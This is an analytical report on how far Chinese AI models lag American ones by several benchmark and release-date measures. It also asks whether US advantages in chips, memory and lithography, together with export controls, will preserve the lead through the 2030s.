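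The formula implies that a model's odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal e raised to the power θᵢ − δⱼ. Dividing one model's odds by another's on the same task cancels the task's difficulty, δⱼ, so the more capable model's odds are higher by the same factor on every task.

CAISI reports ability in points. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, a difference of 460. In the May evaluation, 200 points triple the odds of success, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 times as high (3 to the power 2.3). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) uses a slightly different scale, in which 400 points multiply the odds by ten, and this gives a factor of about 14. Most of the difference between the two factors is probably due to rounding. The statistical uncertainty is larger, because each score has a margin of 28 points either way. If the two errors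 are independent, the factor could be from about 10 to 18.

A factor of 12 to 14 in odds produces different gaps in success rate, depending on how often DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task. It does not mean that GPT-5.5 solves 12 to 14 times as many tasks. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, the formula gives GPT-5.5 a 93 percent chance. If DeepSeek's model solves it 90 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 has a 99 percent chance, and if DeepSeek's model solves it 5 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 has roughly a 40 percent chance. CAISI's actual results vary in much the same way.

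| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 71% | 32% | 39 |
| PortBench (private) | Software engineering | 78% | 44% | 34 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 79% | 74% | 5 |
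| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 97% | 3 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 96% | 3 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 96% | 0 |

The eight-month figure comes from comparing the release dates of models with similar abilities. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly eight months earlier, and the trend lines that CAISI fitted to the two countries' best models are also about eight months apart. The lag was much smaller on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, where V4 Pro was roughly level with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which were about two months old.

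The gap in ability is more sensitive to timing than the lag is. GPT-5.5 came out one day before DeepSeek V4 Pro. Compared with Opus 4.6, released in February, V4 Pro was only 199 points behind, or about a factor of three in odds.

### Objections to CAISI's method

CAISI says it committed to its suite of benchmarks in advance and did not choose them by their results. This is a good answer to sceptics, who may suspect that CAISI picked tests on which Chinese models do badly because it belongs to a government that is competing with China. DeepSeek could not say the same of the benchmarks in its own report.

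Fixing the suite does not show that the weights are right. CAISI weights its five subjects equally, and the benchmarks within each subject equally. Cybersecurity and abstract reasoning have one benchmark each, so each of those benchmarks counts for 20 percent of the total. PortBench counts for another 10 percent, so the three tests with the widest gaps make up half of the total, while the three mathematics competitions share 20 percent. CAISI also estimated the Chinese model's cybersecurity score from only some of the tasks. A suite with more mathematics and less cybersecurity would probably have produced a shorter lag. But cybersecurity and unfamiliar problems seem more relevant to military power than competition mathematics, and tests on which every model scores above 90 percent can hardly show a gap.

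Another objection is that small errors in hosting an open-weight model can make it perform worse than it does on its developer's own servers. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro with the recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. A serious setup error is therefore unlikely, though one that affects only long tasks could have gone undetected. CAISI also gave every model the same agent software and the same budget for each task. This keeps the comparison even but may understate what each model can do, and CAISI acknowledges that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers'.

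Outsiders cannot check PortBench because it is private. CAISI has promised a description of the benchmark and a fuller account of its statistics. In February 2026, CAISI researchers and their colleagues at the National Institute of Standards and Technology recommended that evaluators state their statistical model and its assumptions, and in some cases report results from several such models, according to a summary by Future Ethics. The DeepSeek evaluation states its statistical model and weights but reports only one set of results. Repeating the calculation with other weights would show how much the eight-month figure depends on them.

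### Epoch's index and the meaning of catching up

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) also relies on item response theory, but it uses whole benchmark scores instead of single tasks. It gives each benchmark a difficulty, which is the ability needed to score 50 percent, and a slope, which describes how sharply scores rise with ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) shows how this puts models on one scale even if they have no benchmarks in common. The points have no meaning in themselves, but Epoch AI reported when it launched the index that a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling in the length of tasks models could complete, measured by how long the tasks take people.

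Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged US models by an average of seven months between 2023 and December 2025, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14. That range shows how the lag changed over time and is not a margin of error, so the average is a poor estimate of the lag on any particular day. The maximum came in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which was then 14 months old.

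*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, gives approximate readings from Epoch's chart. The American lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November 2025. In a later comparison, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in July 2026, by 5 points. At 14 points a year, gaps of 3, 9 and 5 points equal about 2.6, 7.7 and 4.3 months. The lead on this index is smaller than it was in 2023, but it has grown and then shrunk since January 2025, which is weak support for a claim that China is about to pass the United States.

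Epoch AI also measures how far open-weight models from any country trail closed ones. This gap is similar to the one between Chinese and American models, because nearly all the leading Chinese models have been open and the leading American ones closed. The two gaps differ because Alibaba has not released the weights of some of its best models, and American developers release open models too. From 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch put the best open models four months behind on average, or 8 points on the index.

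Those four months depend on a generous definition of catching up. Epoch repeatedly resamples its benchmark scores and recalculates the index, and it counts an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of the samples. If the open model's best estimate has to be higher, the lag becomes six months. Dividing the 8-point gap by the usual gain of 14 points a year gives about seven months. Epoch also notes that 8 points is about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The same gap is four to eight and a half months, depending on the method.

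### Counting from release dates

The most recent figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026). He takes an open model's score and counts back to the day a publicly available closed model first matched or exceeded it. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so being open and being Chinese are clearly separate disadvantages.

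Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. That lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, even though Kimi itself does not get worse, so the measured lag depends on whether someone looks just before or just after a release. For a comparison of countries, the count should stop on 23 October, when the model was 52 days behind, because customers could already use it through Moonshot's servers, as Willison noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026).

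Even the choice of starting date can change the measured lag. Suppose an American model scores 100 in January and a better one scores 110 in June, and a Chinese model then scores 100 in July. Under Raschka's rule, the lag is six months, counted from January, when an American model first reached 100. Under Epoch's rule for countries, it is one month, counted from June, when the best American model was last no better than the Chinese one. Both rules are reasonable, but a difference between their figures doesn't show that the lag has changed.

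By Raschka's count, the lag when the weights were released was 130 days for DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. This is some evidence that Chinese models are catching up. But it comes from three prominent releases, each measured when its lag was smallest, and the lag for an American open model, Llama 3.1 405B, was already down to 71 days in 2024.

All these counts are backward-looking. A forward-looking lag is the time the rival will need to match the leader's best current model, so estimating it requires a forecast. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated both kinds of lag for Kimi K3. In July, the model was about 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI. But if the overall Chinese trend continued, it would reach the level of Claude Mythos Preview only in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced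 that model. Moonshot's own trend, which was faster, gave a date of December 2026.

China may have beaten that forecast. scaling01 rated Fable 5 about level with Mythos Preview, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Fable 5 on the index Raschka uses. If both comparisons hold, a Chinese developer took only about six and a half months to catch up with Mythos Preview. However, this argument combines two indices, and estimates from two indices can differ by months for the same model.

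Kimi K3's results vary widely between benchmarks. scaling01 found a lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Agent tasks and short programming problems, which happened to suit the model, make up 58 percent of that index. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reported that Kimi K3 led every model in building web pages but solved about 39 percent of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, where some American models came close to 90 percent. The tests in the Intelligence Index also change from version to version. For comparisons over time, Raschka used the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) designed to keep one scale for models released years apart.

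### Percentages and preference votes

Stanford's 2.7 percent comes from Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by which of two answers people prefer. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 led the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed 2.0, by 39 points. On the usual rating scale, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of being preferred, that lead means people would prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time.

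The percentage means very little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would cut the gap from 2.7 to 1.6 percent without changing the ranking or any of the predicted votes. People may also like an answer without being able to tell whether it is right, and most everyday questions are too easy to separate the best models. The figure is therefore reasonable evidence that Chinese chatbots please users almost as much as American ones, but it can't show how long China would need to match the best American model on difficult tasks.

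Other percentages have similar problems. In March 2026, *Close, But How Close?*, from the AI safety research programme SPAR, found a gap of 1.4 to 6.8 percent between the two countries' best models, depending on the metric. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of around 3 percent, the lowest on record. The Chinese state owns the newspaper and has an interest in reporting a small gap, but Stanford's report gave an equally small one.

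### Training to the test

Developers can raise a model's benchmark score without improving its other work as much. They may train on problems that closely resemble the test, or the published questions may accidentally end up in the training data. A private benchmark makes both less likely.

An analysis from about May 2026 compared the gap between open and closed models on nine public and eight private benchmarks. It set a series of thresholds on each benchmark, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024, and the open model R1 crossed some of the same ones 4.3 months later. By 2026, open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Counting only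 Chinese open models gave nearly the same result.

Training to the test is a plausible explanation for the difference, but there are others. People who run private benchmarks often use independent hosts to keep their questions secret, and these hosts sometimes run open models slightly worse than the developers do. All three of the study's reasoning benchmarks were private, so part of the difference may come from the subject being tested rather than from privacy. Some closed developers may also have had an advantage because secrecy was imperfect. OpenAI had access to material from FrontierMath, for example, and testing closed models on ARC-AGI-2 means sending the questions to the companies that run them. These problems would make the gap on private benchmarks look too large. Chinese models also sometimes do well on private tests. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 second on its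 own private benchmark of long office tasks.

CAISI's results agree with the 17-benchmark study, since DeepSeek V4 Pro did far worse on the two benchmarks that CAISI describes as held out than on most of the others. With so few tests, this is moderate evidence that public benchmarks understate the lag. The evidence would be stronger if a tester wrote new, secret questions in the style of a public benchmark and compared how much the scores of each country's models dropped.

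SPAR found that developers reported scores on average 5 percentage points higher than independent testers did, with no significant difference between American and Chinese companies. This comparison can detect favourable reporting but would miss overtraining, because a model that has trained for a public test will also score high when an independent tester repeats it. SPAR's results therefore don't show whether Chinese developers overtrain more than American ones.

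Small samples add random error. Because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, UK AISI and CAISI could base its overall cyber score on only one benchmark of 41 tasks. If each task counted as either solved or unsolved, a score of 32 percent on 41 tasks would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. Chance also affects the threshold method. The first model to cross a threshold often does so by luck, and closed models usually have more chances because testers run more of them, so the study may start measuring some lags too early.

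These methods give different answers on whether the gap is growing. In the 17-benchmark study, open models came closest in January 2025 and then fell further behind. Epoch's average gap rose slightly, from three months for the period up to October 2025 to four in early 2026. But the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the gap had shrunk from 6–10 months at the start of 2025 to 4–7 months, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

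### Models that outsiders have not seen

Public rankings compare only the models that companies have released. When Kimi K3 came third on the Intelligence Index in July 2026, RANE's *Moonshot's K3 Matches Capabilities of Advanced U.S. AI Models* (2026) noted that the ranking left out Mythos, which Anthropic had not made public. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had been using some version of Mythos Preview since 24 February. The public got Fable 5, a model of about the same ability, on 9 June. If the February version was as good as the one Anthropic later described, the company had that level of ability about three and a half months earlier than the release dates suggest.

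Secrecy on both sides partly cancels out. If each country's developers keep their models private for three months, the lag between releases equals the lag between finished models. More generally,

lag between finished models = lag between releases + leader's delay − rival's delay

Suppose a Chinese model comes out three months after an equal American one, but the American developer waited three and a half months to release its model and the Chinese developer waited one. The real lag is then five and a half months. scaling01 suggests that more thorough safety testing by American companies could add about a month to the gap. But a Chinese company or state laboratory might also be keeping a strong model private, and if it held the model back long enough, China could be closer than it looks, or even ahead.

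For American developers, the best evidence of a hidden model is the developer's own statement of when its staff began using it, ideally confirmed by a government tester that examined the model before release. A Chinese release would be informative if it were far above the developer's earlier trend and the developer then revealed that it had finished the model long before. Results that experts can check, such as a mathematical proof or a new kind of cyberattack, would be strong evidence if no public model could produce them and people had not done most of the work.

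If a Chinese developer used many chips for months without releasing anything, that would be much weaker evidence. The developer might have a secret model, but its training run might have failed, or it might be using the chips to serve customers. The absence of leaks is also weak evidence, because American testers mostly examine Chinese models that are already public, just as the U-2 flights searched only part of the Soviet Union.

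### Which figure to use

A lag figure is useful for judging a window only if its method fits the question.

| Question | Suitable measure | Figure and date |
|---|---|---|
| How old is the best closed model that anyone can now match with a download? | Open against closed models, by release date | 93 days (Raschka, 3 December 2026) |
| How far behind is China on a broad set of hard tasks? | US against Chinese models, on a suite fixed in advance | About 8 months (CAISI, May 2026) |
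| How far behind are open models on problems they could not prepare for? | Open against closed models, on private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months (17-benchmark study, about May 2026) |
| Has China been catching up? | US against Chinese models, by one method over time | Leads of 3, 9 and 5 ECI points (January 2025, November 2025, mid-2026) |
| When will China match the best American model? | A forward-looking forecast | 11 months for Mythos Preview (scaling01, July 2026), probably too long |
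| Do users notice a difference? | Preference votes | 39 Arena points (Stanford, March 2026) |

Most window claims depend on how far apart the two countries' best models are now, including the unreleased ones, and no figure in the table measures that. A rough estimate can start from Kimi K3.1 Pro's 93-day lag. In the spring, open models were nearly twice as far behind on private benchmarks as on public ones, and if that still holds, the lag on unfamiliar problems is about six months. Longer delays before American releases could add a few months, while a hidden Chinese model would reduce the lag. For a claim about one danger, such as cyberattacks, a test of that ability is a better guide than any overall lag, because lags vary by ability. Kimi K3, for example, led the world at building web pages while it was far behind in mathematics.

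## Whether chip production will preserve the lead

Compute is a better guide to who will be ahead in 2030 than a lag of a few months in December 2026. Compute limits the size of a training run, the number of experiments researchers can try beforehand, and the number of AI agents a country can keep running. These uses compete for the same chips. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training and the other half for serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

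Compute is also a leading indicator, because new capacity takes years to build. Buildings at Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, have taken about two years to go from the start of shell construction to full operation, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, which uses satellite images and company disclosures. Chip factories also take years to build, so the chips that Chinese developers will have in 2028 depend largely on buildings and machines that companies are ordering now.

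Analysts usually count compute in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the arithmetic performance of one H100, a chip that the American designer Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The unit lets analysts add up chips of different strengths, but it leaves out memory, networking and software.

### How much compute each country has

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips that China makes itself. That is a US lead of about 7 to 1. The estimate dates from October 2026 and relies on customs records.

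Smuggling makes the Chinese share uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The 90 percent confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Legal imports and domestic production came to roughly 1.2 million, so China probably had between 1.5 and 2.8 million in all.

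Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling into China in two ways. The first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing from legitimate supply chains, then adjusted for undetected cases, which gave about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by their likely sales, which gave about 700,000. The estimates' agreement is only partly reassuring, because both methods use some of the same journalism and the first depends on a guess that investigators detect between 10 and 80 percent of diverted chips. As a separate check, trade records show that China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

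Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, and nobody has published a good estimate of how many. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a lower bound of 670,000 H100-equivalents and an upper bound of 9 million. The lower bound would add about a third to what China had at home at the end of 2025, and the upper bound would bring the total to nearly six times that amount. Chinese customers are unlikely to be renting as much as the upper bound, but the range is so wide that a 7-to-1 ratio of chips located in each country is a poor guide to who uses them.

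The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its data on Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds, because they cover only verified systems and China discloses little.

### What Huawei and SMIC can make

Huawei designs most of China's AI chips, and the Shanghai manufacturer SMIC makes a growing share of their processors. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million AI chips in 2026 and Huawei 1.5 million, a ratio of about 4 to 1. But Nvidia's average chip does almost seven times as much arithmetic as Huawei's, so the gap in compute is about 26 to 1, or 23 million H100-equivalents against 880,000. Comparing the numbers of chips without adjusting for quality makes Huawei look far stronger than it is.

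Comparing Huawei with Nvidia only approximates a comparison of China with the United States. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of Chinese output, which would put the national total at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia sells to customers around the world, but the United States also has other suppliers. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than twice Huawei's output for the year.

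One bottleneck is lithography, the process of printing circuits on silicon with light. American export controls keep the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, out of China. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC uses older machines and exposes the same layer several times, which is slow and expensive. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half as many as the process that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC will use for Nvidia's next generation of chips. Epoch AI expects China to lack its own advanced machines until after 2030.

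Size makes the problem worse. If defects fall at random on a wafer, the share of chips without any is

Y = e^(−DA)

where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the chip's area. Suppose 70 percent of Huawei's phone chips, which measure 137 square millimetres, come out sound. At the same defect rate, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre chips would. This probably explains why Huawei built its newest AI chip, the Ascend 950, from two pieces of about 400 square millimetres instead of two of about 665. At that illustrative defect rate, the change would raise the yield of each piece from 18 to 35 percent.

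The tighter bottleneck now is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before American controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. It estimates that only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year use Chinese HBM. Half of the total use a slower kind of memory, and the rest depend on stockpiled or smuggled stacks. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, Nvidia's output in 2026 would be nearly 200 times Huawei's, instead of 26 times.

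Even 240,000 may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume, although Huawei was shipping some from a source it had not named.

Chinese memory production should grow quickly. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT, the largest Chinese memory maker, will devote 100,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM would then shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but its advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory would grow from 2.7-fold to 9-fold. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei would still make about 1 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2028. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply, which Epoch AI considers implausible, it would reach 11 percent.

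For 2030, an optimistic scenario gives Huawei 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. That is less than Nvidia's expected output in 2026.

Huawei partly makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its new SuperPoD links up to 8,192 chips, while a standard Nvidia rack holds 72. But any two chips in the Nvidia rack can exchange data at full speed, whereas distant chips in the SuperPoD share links that may be congested. Huawei has not published measurements showing how much this matters. Huawei does better on memory bandwidth, which limits how fast many models can generate text. By that measure, its output in 2028 would be 3.2 percent of Nvidia's instead of 1 percent.

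### Why the estimates differ

Other analysts give very different figures for Chinese production. *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* (Ostrovsky, 2026) cites a January CNAS report on a possible sale of 890,000 Nvidia chips to China. CNAS estimated that this was more than double what Chinese manufacturers would make in 2026, which implies fewer than 445,000 chips. Epoch AI's figure for Huawei alone is over three times as high. Half of the chips in Epoch AI's count use the slower memory, so counting only chips with HBM, or adjusting for quality, would give a much smaller number.

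Futurum's *Escape Velocity* is far more optimistic about China. It predicts that Chinese AI processors will "break free" in 2027 or 2028, citing Huawei's revenue from them, which it says rose from $340 million in the third quarter of 2023 to $4.73 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Revenue is a poor measure of output because prices rise in a shortage. The figures are also hard to reconcile with Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report that Huawei earned $7.5 billion from AI chips in all of 2025 and expects $12 billion in 2026. If Futurum is right, Huawei was already earning at an annual rate of nearly $19 billion by the end of 2025.

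Futurum and Epoch AI disagree partly because they address different questions. Futurum is mainly concerned with dependence on foreign suppliers, while Epoch AI compares output. A country can end that dependence and still have much less compute than its rival.

Trends in chip quality can also reverse within a product generation. Epoch AI's earlier article *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* described Chinese hardware as closing the gap on paper. In a newer report, Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage per chip to grow from about 7-fold to 17.5-fold by 2027.

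### Export controls and rented chips

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. It partly relaxed them in January 2026. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*, the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse exports of chips such as Nvidia's H200 and began to consider them case by case. The 890,000 chips in the CNAS report were H200s. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so the sale would have roughly matched Huawei's output for 2026. But Chinese customs officials initially blocked the chips, and the shipments stalled.

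Chinese companies may also have bought restricted chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, according to Quartz (2026). In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department office that runs the controls, issued guidance telling exporters they still need a licence to supply any company headquartered in China, wherever it operates.

Chinese customers could still generally rent American chips in foreign data centres without breaking the law. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 now requires licences, to limit Chinese companies' access to large amounts of compute in overseas data centres. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses overseas compute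 entirely. Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, has missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. One source blamed this partly on American companies' defences against distillation, and said the new rule could delay the model until 2027.

If the time needed to build a model is inversely proportional to compute, a doubling of that time implies that about half of Moonshot's compute is overseas. Longer gaps between models would also increase Moonshot's lag. By Raschka's count, its last two flagship models came out two to three months behind the best American ones. If its next models were still that close on release but came out only once a year, its lag would grow to 14 or 15 months before each new one, compared with 8 or 9 months now. The national lag would grow less because other Chinese developers would release models in the meantime.

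Unnamed people reported this expectation, and it is about a complete cut-off, which licensing may not bring about. Moonshot could also have reason to exaggerate if it wants help from Beijing. The early market evidence is thin. The price of renting a B300, one of Nvidia's best chips, fell 7 percent between the end of October and late November, which is consistent with a loss of Chinese customers but could easily have other causes.

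### Electricity

China is ahead in electricity. It has produced more energy than the United States since 2010. Chris Miller, who wrote a history of the chip industry, told Ostrovsky that energy is the input to AI in which the United States is "least competitive". Aschenbrenner's version of the overtaking claim relied on this advantage.

So far, a shortage of chips has limited AI in China more than a shortage of electricity. Horinger uses 170 megawatts to run an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 would need less than 2 gigawatts, while AI worldwide already draws tens of gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

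Cheap, plentiful power makes inefficient chips easier to tolerate. OpenAI's data centres needed about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent at the end of 2025, roughly half as much as Horinger. Electricity could become decisive if chips stopped being scarce. For example, China might develop advanced lithography in the early 2030s while American data centres were still waiting for power. China could more plausibly overtake the United States in compute this way than through anything likely to happen by 2028.

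### Calculating the time to parity

A claim that China is catching up in compute needs a ratio and two growth rates. Suppose the leader has R times as much compute as the rival. The leader's compute grows by a factor of gU each year and the rival's by gC. After t years, the ratio is R × (gU/gC)ᵗ. Setting this equal to 1 and taking logarithms gives the time to parity:

t = ln(R) / ln(gC/gU)

Global growth is a reasonable starting point for gU. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. It found some signs of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant.

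If the leader has 5 times as much compute and grows 2.5-fold a year, a rival growing 3-fold a year needs about 8.8 years to catch up, and one growing 5-fold needs 2.3 years. The table gives the catch-up time in years for other combinations, with the leader's annual growth factor, gU, fixed at 2.5.

| Leader's advantage (R) | gC = 2.5 | gC = 2.75 | gC = 3 | gC = 4 | gC = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
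| 5 | Never | 16.9 | 8.8 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| 7 | Never | 20.4 | 10.7 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| 25 | Never | 33.8 | 17.7 | 6.8 | 4.6 |

How long the lead lasts depends much more on growth than on the starting ratio. Raising that ratio, R, from 5 to 25 only doubles the time, while raising Chinese growth, gC, from 3 to 5 cuts it by about three quarters. Uncertainty about how many chips smugglers have already delivered therefore matters less than uncertainty about how fast Chinese supply will grow.

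By the same formula, China's compute would have to grow 6.6-fold a year to erase a 7-to-1 gap in two years. Huawei's chip production is not quite doubling in 2026, from 800,000 to 1.5 million.

The formula gives a much later date when applied to Epoch AI's forecast for Chinese HBM. Nvidia's advantage in annual output falls from about 200-fold in 2026 to 100-fold in 2028, a factor of 1.41 a year. At that pace, Huawei would need another 13 years to match Nvidia's output. In the optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei's output grows almost 4-fold a year after 2028. If that growth continued and Nvidia kept doubling its output each year, Huawei would match Nvidia in the mid-2030s. These dates are for annual production. The total number of chips in use would take longer to even out because the United States would still have a larger stock from earlier years.

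A 13-year extrapolation is too long to take literally. A Chinese breakthrough in lithography would raise gC, and a shortage of American power would lower gU. War or a blockade could also stop TSMC's factories in Taiwan, on which Nvidia depends. Epoch AI estimates that China as a whole is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States, but a disruption could still threaten the American lead in AI chips.

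A projected date for the end of the lead is meaningless unless Chinese and American growth are calculated using the same measure. Capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by an Epoch AI index that accounts for memory and communication between chips, while raw arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### Do export controls lengthen the lead?

The case for export controls is that they restrict what Huawei most lacks. McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia and that the controls should stay. Epoch AI finds that the controls limit the number of chips, by restricting high-bandwidth memory and lithography machines, and also limit each chip's performance. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the bans on advanced chips.

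Opponents reply that banning Nvidia's chips sends Nvidia's customers to Chinese companies. Deng (2026) reported in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* that both firms were set to expand their share as Nvidia retreated. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* points out that shortages also lead Chinese developers to get more out of the chips they have. The dispute has also led China to cut off rare earth minerals and magnets to the United States.

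Epoch AI describes a possible feedback loop in which developers who have to use Huawei's chips find faults in its software, Huawei fixes them, and the next developer has an easier time. The software is still years behind Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, it could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and it went back to Nvidia.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argues that selling China more chips would not slow its drive for self-sufficiency. Huawei cannot make enough chips for the customers it already has, so losing some to Nvidia would barely affect its output. Beijing could also reserve part of the market for Chinese suppliers. Customs officials blocked the H200s, which supports this second point, though Miller suspects that China may have wanted to look less dependent on American chips than it is.

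The dispute depends on whether demand or supply limits Chinese chipmakers. As long as Huawei sells everything it can make, extra customers do not raise its output this year, but they may raise it later by paying for new factories and improving the software. This argument applies mainly to controls on finished chips, since restricting lithography machines and HBM directly limits what Huawei can produce.

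The formula shows that a small rise in Chinese growth would cancel the delay from controls. Suppose controls double the American advantage from 5 to 10. If Chinese compute still grows 3-fold a year, parity comes after 12.6 years instead of 8.8. But if controls also raise Chinese growth from 3-fold to 3.25-fold, parity comes after 8.8 years, as it would have without them. No one can observe how fast Chinese output would have grown without controls, so their effect on growth cannot be measured directly. Up to 2030, the evidence suggests that controls lengthen the lead, because HBM and lithography are the bottlenecks and neither has an easy substitute. Whether controls lengthen the lead after 2030 is much less clear.

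### Which readings would matter

The table sorts possible developments by what they would indicate about the American lead in compute.

| What to watch | Lasting lead | Closing lead | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth of compute, adjusted for quality | For two years, China grows no faster than the US | China grows 4-fold or more while the US stays near 2.5-fold | One strong quarter |
| Chinese HBM | CXMT makes no more than 100,000 wafers a month in 2028 | Output far above that, with good yields | A company announces a new factory |
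| Lithography | SMIC still relies on the older machines | SMIC mass-produces chips with Chinese extreme ultraviolet machines | A laboratory demonstrates a prototype |
| Training hardware | Chinese developers choose Nvidia whenever they can | Several train leading models entirely on Chinese chips | A developer adapts a finished model to run on Huawei chips |
| Overseas compute | Several developers slow down after losing access | They lose access and keep their pace | One model is late |

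The current evidence on training hardware is mixed. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found only one notable developer, Zhipu (also known as Z.AI), whose documents disclosed training on Huawei's AI chips. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a bolder claim by the Chinese company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Training such a model on domestic chips would be an important step, but it would not show that China can make enough chips to train and run models on the American scale.

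Announcements of new capacity are especially easy to misread. One report suggested that Horinger could eventually have 50 buildings, but Epoch AI judged that only three with the cooling needed for AI were operating by August 2026. One of them was structurally complete except for some cooling towers in February 2025 but did not start operating until about May 2026. Only about three quarters of the racks in the area were reportedly in use. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's site reached about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026, matching the size of the world's largest AI data centre two years earlier.

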